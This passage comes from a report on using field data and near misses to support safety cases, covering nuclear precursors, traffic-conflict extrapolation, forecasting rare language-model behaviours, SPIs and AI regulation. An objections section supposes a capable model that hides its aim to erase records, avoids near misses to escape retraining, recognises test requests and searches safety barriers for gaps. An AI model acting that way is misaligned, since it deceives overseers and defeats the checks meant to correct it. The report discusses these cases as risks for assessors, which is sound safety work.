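The number of precursors is a poor guide to the total risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Sattison also warns against reading long-term trends into the reports, because the screening rules and risk models changed repeatedly.

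### Extrapolating from close calls on the road

Traffic researchers estimate escalation without an event tree. They measure how close each near miss came to a crash and extend the pattern to collisions. They use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a data set and which engineers also use to estimate rare floods.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A crash is a time of zero. The method has four steps:

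1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter.
2. Choose a threshold of c seconds and keep only the encounters that came closer than that.
3. Fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far these encounters went past the threshold. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ.
4. Extend the curve to zero seconds. The probability that an encounter past the threshold is a crash is (1 + ξ × c ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ).

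At one junction in Leeds, the threshold was 0.8 seconds, the scale 0.21 and the shape −0.15, which gives a crash probability of 0.35%. This result is very sensitive to the shape. At −0.20, the probability would be 0.08%, and at −0.27 it would be zero because the curve would end just short of zero seconds. In five repeats of the same simulation, the estimated shape ranged from −0.26 to −0.14, although the scale and threshold varied too.

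Liu and colleagues simulated the morning peak at five Leeds junctions and compared their predicted crash rates with police records for 2021 to 2023. With a machine-learning model of driving, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the real crash rates when the researchers averaged the repeated simulations, and three did when they pooled the data. A conventional traffic simulator with default settings gave no useful predictions. The machine-learning model also produced simulated crashes, but counting them directly was useless because it gave zero at some junctions and 47,304 crashes a year at another.

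Five successes out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intervals around the real crash rates are wide. Each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years. One of the three successes with pooled data predicted 0.04 crashes a year when the actual rate was 0.33. The published formula also appears to omit the number of encounters past the threshold, which the basic equation requires. The published parameters roughly reproduce the predictions only when that number is left out. If each simulation had dozens of such encounters, the corrected predictions would be dozens of times higher and would no longer match the real crashes.

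The method is attractive because it is fast. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, an early study of right-angle collisions, found that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. The estimates are that precise only if the curve is accurate all the way to zero.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They later added near misses with roadside infrastructure. An estimate based only on near misses with other vehicles would leave out the risk of hitting a barrier. Betschinske and colleagues concluded that no alternative they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

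### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can have near misses that leave no trace. For example, a request that it handled safely once might produce a harmful answer in 1 of every 500 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate the request's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast how the model will behave across many more requests.

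They first measure the probability for each of a few hundred or a thousand test requests. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a scale that extreme value theory suggests should make the pattern straight. If p is the highest probability to expect among n requests, the line means that

−ln p = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from the fit. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Every tenfold increase in requests then cuts −ln p by a third:

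| Number of requests | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show nothing wrong. But a million requests from the same source would probably include at least one that produces the harmful answer fairly often.

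Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

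Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about ten. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from its behaviour as an agent.

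The AI company could rerun 1,000 stored requests 1,000 times each in a test copy and record how often each one leads to a bulk deletion. Even after these million runs, most requests with a deletion probability well below 1 in 1,000 would have a count of zero. There is no shortcut like the exact-sentence calculation, because an agent can reach the same deletion through many different sequences of actions.

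The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the mix of requests or attackers who adapt to the model. They tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had measured, though they expect the method to work beyond that range.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers use a simpler rule, that minor and severe accidents occur in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird used about 1.75 million accident reports to propose a different ratio, with one serious injury to 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible harm. These figures form a triangle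 when drawn as layers, and managers often conclude that reducing the number of incidents at the base will proportionally reduce the number of severe injuries at the tip.

A 2018 study of more than 25,000 American mining sites, by Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, found that sites with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. This gives some support to using minor injuries to choose which sites to inspect. Using them this way does not require a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths.

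In other cases, fewer injuries did not mean fewer deaths. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen reported in 1998 that in Finnish construction, years with fewer non-fatal accidents tended to have more deaths. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions, which have different causes.

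Waymo's figures are also inconsistent with a fixed ratio of serious to minor incidents. Its taxis' injury crashes were 82% below the human level. If their serious crashes had been too, there would have been about 10, but there were 3. A count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The ratio was lower for Waymo's taxis than for human drivers, but an AI agent could equally make fewer small mistakes than human staff and cause more disasters.

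### Objections and replies

**Fixing the causes of near misses changes the ratio of catastrophes to near misses.** Suppose 36 of the agent's 40 near misses are of a kind that escalates once in 10,000 times, and the other four are of a kind that does so once in 100. If engineers eliminate the common kind, near misses fall by 90%, but the risk of a catastrophe falls by only 8%. An assessor can avoid overestimating the reduction in risk by estimating the chance of escalation separately for each kind, as the nuclear programme does for each event, and by repeating the estimate after every fix.

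**People report near misses selectively.** Near-miss counts therefore need the same correction for the detection rate as failure counts. The nuclear programme has mandatory reports and resident inspectors, but even its plants do not usually have to report the failure of one unit when a duplicate is available.

**A catastrophe may have no near misses.** For example, the agent might erase the records through a tool that bypasses the confirmation step. The bound of 5 per 100 million does not cover catastrophes outside the known path. For those, a million tasks without a catastrophe still support only a bound of 3 per million. Wheatley and colleagues reply that every major nuclear accident had forerunners. But forerunners are easier to find in hindsight, so a better check is to count how many past failures followed a path that someone had listed beforehand. If all of 20 past failures did, the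 company could be 95% confident that at least 86% of such failures do. It would still have to argue that catastrophes are like those failures.

**A capable AI system might avoid near misses deliberately.** If a model aimed to erase the records and predicted that a blocked attempt would lead to retraining, it would make no attempt until it expected to succeed. Until then, its record would look the same as a harmless model's, so an assessor who began with a 1% suspicion that the model was of this kind would still have a 1% suspicion after a million clean tasks. The method of Jones and colleagues would not help either if the model could recognise test requests, because the measured probabilities would be close to zero.

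Less capable models would probably misjudge their chances first and leave failed attempts as a warning, provided that abilities grow gradually and someone recognises the attempts. A better defence is a barrier that works whatever the model's aims, such as a rule that two people must approve any bulk deletion, but testing it with ordinary commands gives the wrong escalation probability. If the barrier stops 3,000 typical commands but one unusual command would get through, a careless agent will almost never find the gap, while a model searching for it might. The company therefore needs skilled testers to try to defeat the barrier, and the result is more a judgement about their skill than a failure rate.

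### What an assessor may accept

An assessor can accept a bound based on near misses for catastrophes that follow named paths if the company defined the near misses before counting them and has separate evidence on how often each kind escalates. The company should also state the joint confidence and explain why it thinks other paths are rare. If it cannot, the rule of three still sets the bound for all catastrophes.

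Extrapolations deserve less weight because they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They suit decisions such as how widely to release a model or which requests to investigate first. An assessor who uses one to support a claim that the failure rate is below a limit should ask for a forecast well below that limit, and for a test of the same method on less severe failures that the company can count. A fall in near misses alone should not count as evidence that catastrophes have become less likely.

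Near misses can weaken a claim much faster than they can support it. Suppose one of the agent's next forty bulk-delete commands gets past the confirmation step, and only a backup saves the records. If the escalation probability were at most 0.1%, the chance of this would be at most 4%. The company would have to withdraw its bound of 5 per 100 million, even though it had lost no data. This makes near misses useful leading indicators in a safety case, provided the company decides in advance which results would overturn the claim.

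## Connecting field data to the safety case

A measurement can overturn a claim only if someone has decided beforehand which claim it tests and what result would be bad enough to reject it. A safety case makes these decisions visible by linking each measurement to part of the argument.

### Attaching a measurement to a claim

UL 4600, a US safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, connects field data to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that a metric on the wrong side of its threshold counts as a violation of the claim. Cornering smoothness, for example, matters to passengers, but it is an SPI only if the safety case relies on it.

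Koopman (2021), one of the standard's main authors, uses the example of a claim that a car avoids pedestrians. This claim depends on smaller claims that the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it cannot. Pedestrian collisions per million miles would be a lagging indicator for the main claim, because it measures harm that has already happened. The share of pedestrians the car detects late would be a leading indicator for the detection claim, because it can rise before anyone is hurt. A leading indicator can also track an assumption, such as how much of the driving takes place at night.

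Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, choose indicators by asking what could defeat each part of the safety case in service. In their example, the claim that a car's object detector meets its safety requirement could fail if the fleet missed too many objects, if the surroundings differed from those the developers predicted, or if someone changed the detector or the vehicle after testing. For each possibility, engineers specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what result triggers a response.

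A car cannot directly measure some quantities, such as the number of pedestrians it failed to detect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests substitutes such as the detector's uncertainty, the weather and the car's speed. The company then needs separate evidence that the substitute correlates with the number of missed pedestrians.

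### Safety cases that change in service

Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case to get a system approved and did not expect to revise it often. On this view, as summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) instead treats revision as normal and illustrates the idea with an aviation system. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (Habli) describes a cycle of identifying what is uncertain, monitoring it, analysing the data and responding.

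Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how field data could revise the risk figures in such a case. In their example, a neural network helps steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway, and a safeguard disengages the network when it goes wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). The safeguard's performance indicator allows two failures in ten taxi operations. Staff then let the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, so that planes spend less time on the runway, and the safeguard fails in four of ten operations.

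Adding these results to the test data lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability to 71%. Together with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, this raises the estimated chance of an aircraft leaving the side of the runway by 49%. If staff also relax the emergency braking, the estimated chance rises to 15 times its original level. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, in which staff loosen one safeguard after another and the growing risk is hard to notice because no aircraft has left the runway.

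The calculation is useful, but missing the indicator's threshold is weak evidence that reliability has dropped, because a safeguard that was still exactly 75% reliable would fail more than twice in ten operations 47% of the time. Denney and Pai offer the numbers only as illustrations. Their software, AdvoCATE, imports live data and shows each indicator in green or red beside the parts of the safety case it supports. The prototype carries forward best estimates without their uncertainty, and Denney and Pai have yet to try conservative Bayesian inference in it.

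In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the proposal combines SPIs with "checkable" safety arguments, which link claims to the current state of the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, in which test results support each smaller claim. If a new version passed a hacking test that the old one had failed, the claims resting on that test would need revision. Software can trace which claims a change affects, but people still have to judge whether the argument holds.

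*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a reusable template for claiming that a system remains safe after an update. The company must show that it followed its change procedure, that there is "no statistically significant degradation" in safety, that the SPIs are within preset limits, and that someone approved the revised case. The second requirement is a mistake, because small tests rarely find significant differences. If the old version failed one of 100 stored tasks and the new one failed four, the difference would not be significant. The company should instead have to show that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin, as another template in the same paper requires.

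The paper's worked example, an AI system that helps evaluate government tenders, uses 200 synthetic tenders and no field data. The paper also warns that live evidence could overwhelm reviewers, that revising arguments automatically is computationally complex, and that there are no common standards for this.

### Updating confidence automatically

Herd and Heinemann automate part of the judgement with subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, the three are

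belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

One example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the initial belief is 0.956. In a driving simulator, a monitor examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half the nearby cones.

The method adds each batch of frames to the earlier evidence. If the batch includes violations, it also moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the batch's own disbelief. One bad frame in ten would lower belief from 0.956 to about 0.88, whereas simply adding those ten frames to the test counts would change belief by less than 0.001. Herd and Heinemann want this strong reaction because a violation should prompt quick action, while a lack of violations is weak evidence that builds up slowly.

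The resulting figure can serve as an early warning, but it has no guaranteed error rate. It depends on batch size, since one bad observation in a batch of 1,000 would lower belief by only about 0.1%. Herd and Heinemann say the thresholds may need extensive tuning and the method relies on accurate data. Their simulator supplied the true positions of the cones, which a car on the road would not have. They also assume batches are independent, and leave combining leading and lagging indicators to future work.

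### Four claims about the AI service

The AI company could build its safety case on four claims. It would base the thresholds for the first two on evidence from betting tests, because the observed rates vary too much by chance.

| Claim | Indicator | Supported when | Broken when | Owner | Action if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has fewer than 1 serious failure per 10,000 tasks | Recorded serious failures | Supporting test reaches 20 | Alarm test reaches 1,000 | Safety manager | Restrict the agent to answering questions; withdraw the claim |
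| Monitoring finds at least half of serious failures | Planted failures caught, out of 20 a week | Supporting test reaches 20 | Alarm test reaches 100 | Head of monitoring | Suspend the failure-rate claim; have staff approve refunds |
| Requests are close enough to those in the record | Each type's current share ÷ its share in the record | Largest ratio is below limit ÷ current upper bound | Largest ratio reaches that figure | Product manager | Restrict the agent; send the extra requests to staff |
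| The agent is the version in the record | Change log, and actions on 1,000 stored tasks | Log matches and fewer than 40 actions differ | Log does not match, or 40 or more actions differ | Release engineer | Roll back to the recorded version |

The detection test is a bet that the monitoring finds 80% of failures, against the hypothesis that it finds half or fewer. Each planted failure that the monitoring finds multiplies the evidence by 1.6, and each miss multiplies it by 0.4. Finding 16 of the first 20 gives evidence of 47, which is enough to reject the hypothesis. The alarm uses the reverse bet and starts a new one each week, so a threshold of 100 allows one false alarm per 100 weeks on average.

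With the limit halved to allow for missed failures, the supporting test for the failure rate reaches 20 on day 75 if the log contains no serious failures. The company can run both supporting tests without a stricter threshold, because an agent that breaks its limit can pass both only if one particular test passes falsely. This is the failure test if the monitoring finds at least half the failures, and the detection test if it finds fewer. The chance of passing both is therefore at most 5%, provided the detection rate stays constant and planted failures are as hard to find as real ones.

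Missed failures slow the failure-rate alarm much more. If only half the failures were logged, the alarm would take about 87 days instead of 17 to detect a rise to five times the limit, assuming the company had chosen the best bet for that situation. About 44 serious failures would occur in that time. The safety manager should therefore investigate every serious failure the same day, without waiting for the alarm, and run a faster alarm on minor failures.

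The threshold for the mix of requests loosens as evidence accumulates. On day 75 the upper bound on the failure rate is just below the limit, so the record would not support the claim for a riskier mix. By day 150, with no recorded failures, the bound has fallen to half the limit. Complicated requests could then rise from 5% of tasks to just under 10% without undermining the claim, as long as the agent's failure rate on each type of request stays the same.

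*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that a supplier may update a model without notice, so the version check needs stored tasks as well as a log. The agent's actions also vary from run to run, even when the version is the same. If the recorded version takes a different action on 2% of stored tasks when engineers rerun them, the nightly check would find about 20 differences, and 40 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 nights. After a planned update, the company starts a new record and decides separately how much of the old one still counts.

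### Missing a threshold and lacking evidence

On day 30, with no recorded failures, the supporting test has reached only 3.3. The claim is unsupported, but nothing suggests that it is false. The company should keep its launch precautions, such as staff approval of refunds, while it collects more data, and it should not tell customers that the record supports its limit. If the company rolled back every version that lacked evidence, it could never introduce a new version, because each starts with no field record.

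When the alarm test reaches 1,000, the data are evidence of a failure rate above the limit. Collecting more data under the same conditions would expose customers to harm, so the company should restrict the agent before investigating. If the alarm proves false, the company can restore the service and record the reason.

If one of the other three claims fails, the failure-rate claim normally loses its support but isn't proven false. If the monitoring stops working, for example, the agent may be as safe as before, but a clean log is no longer evidence of that. The company should suspend the claim and add precautions until it has repaired the monitoring. It should then exclude the affected tasks from the supporting test but keep any failures it finds in them.

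A dashboard that shows only red and green can hide a lack of evidence. If a data feed fails, the count of violations stays at zero and the indicator stays green. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty in a claim when fresh data stop arriving. More simply, the AI company could show three states: supported, unsettled and broken.

An unsettled claim also needs a deadline, or the company could run an unproven service indefinitely. An agent whose failure rate is a fifth of the limit would take about 125 days on average to pass the supporting test if half its failures were missed. The company could set a review for day 180. If the claim were still unsettled then, the safety manager would have to justify continuing, narrow the agent's tasks or propose a weaker claim.

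### What companies do

BMW has a response plan of this kind for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. In such a manoeuvre, the car brings itself to a safe state, usually by stopping. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in one area, preset criteria require an immediate shutdown there. The paper reports that the system is performing within expected norms, but it includes neither the counts nor the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check this.

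For driverless taxis, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that UL 4600 sets goals without prescribing a design process or safety method, so two companies could follow the standard with very different indicators. Waymo published an outline of its own safety case in 2023, with separate arguments about hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its daily operation. Waymo publishes its crash figures, which are lagging indicators, without thresholds at which it would withdraw a claim.

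AI developers have less experience revising safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for research on when and how developers should update a case after deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring and to decisions based on it. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical uses of dynamic safety cases are scarce in robotics too.

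Developers do act on field evidence. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins. Both companies were responding to events rather than to a threshold tied to a claim, and neither revised a stated failure rate. Developers also cannot use the risk report published with a new model to revise that model's failure rate from field data, because most of the data does not exist yet.

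### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life under a written plan, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner if someone has died (10 days) or the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure (two days). The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027, so providers need to check which date applies to them. A booking agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

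Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but it would not include a double refund.

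US law also lets medical device makers get planned changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of intended changes, such as retraining a model on new data. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for the tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI company could similarly agree with its assessor, before an update, on the results that would justify releasing it.

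UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, including those for traffic jams. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service, deal with any safety gaps they find and report critical incidents to the approval authority. Like the other rules, it requires companies to learn from field data but does not specify a statistical test.

### Objections to live safety cases

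Engineers who attach an indicator to every claim may receive more alarms than they can investigate. With 100 indicators, each allowed one false alarm per 1,000 days, they would get a false alarm every ten days on average, which is manageable. If they tested each day's data separately at the 5% level, they would get about five false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Herd and Heinemann suggest responding only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period. That is reasonable for leading indicators but would be dangerous for serious failures.

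Companies may also choose indicators because the data are easy to collect. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy start from the claims because, they say, existing approaches often depend on whatever information is available. Even a carefully chosen indicator may not work. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, propose "meta-SPIs" that monitor whether the SPIs perform as expected. The AI company's planted failures check its failure count in this way. The company could also count the serious failures that occurred while every leading indicator looked normal. Several such cases would show that it was tracking the wrong indicators.

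The hardest objection to answer is that developers assess the safety of their own systems. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that driverless-car companies have an incentive to cherry-pick. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, including evidence that could change the design.

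Even with live data, the AI company can make self-serving judgements, because it decides what counts as a failure and can loosen an inconvenient threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each safety case, and that a registry keep the approved versions. An assessor could hold a dated copy of the company's definitions and thresholds, plant some of the test failures without telling the monitoring team, and receive the raw counts directly. The assessor could then recalculate every claim's status and check whether the company took the action it had promised.
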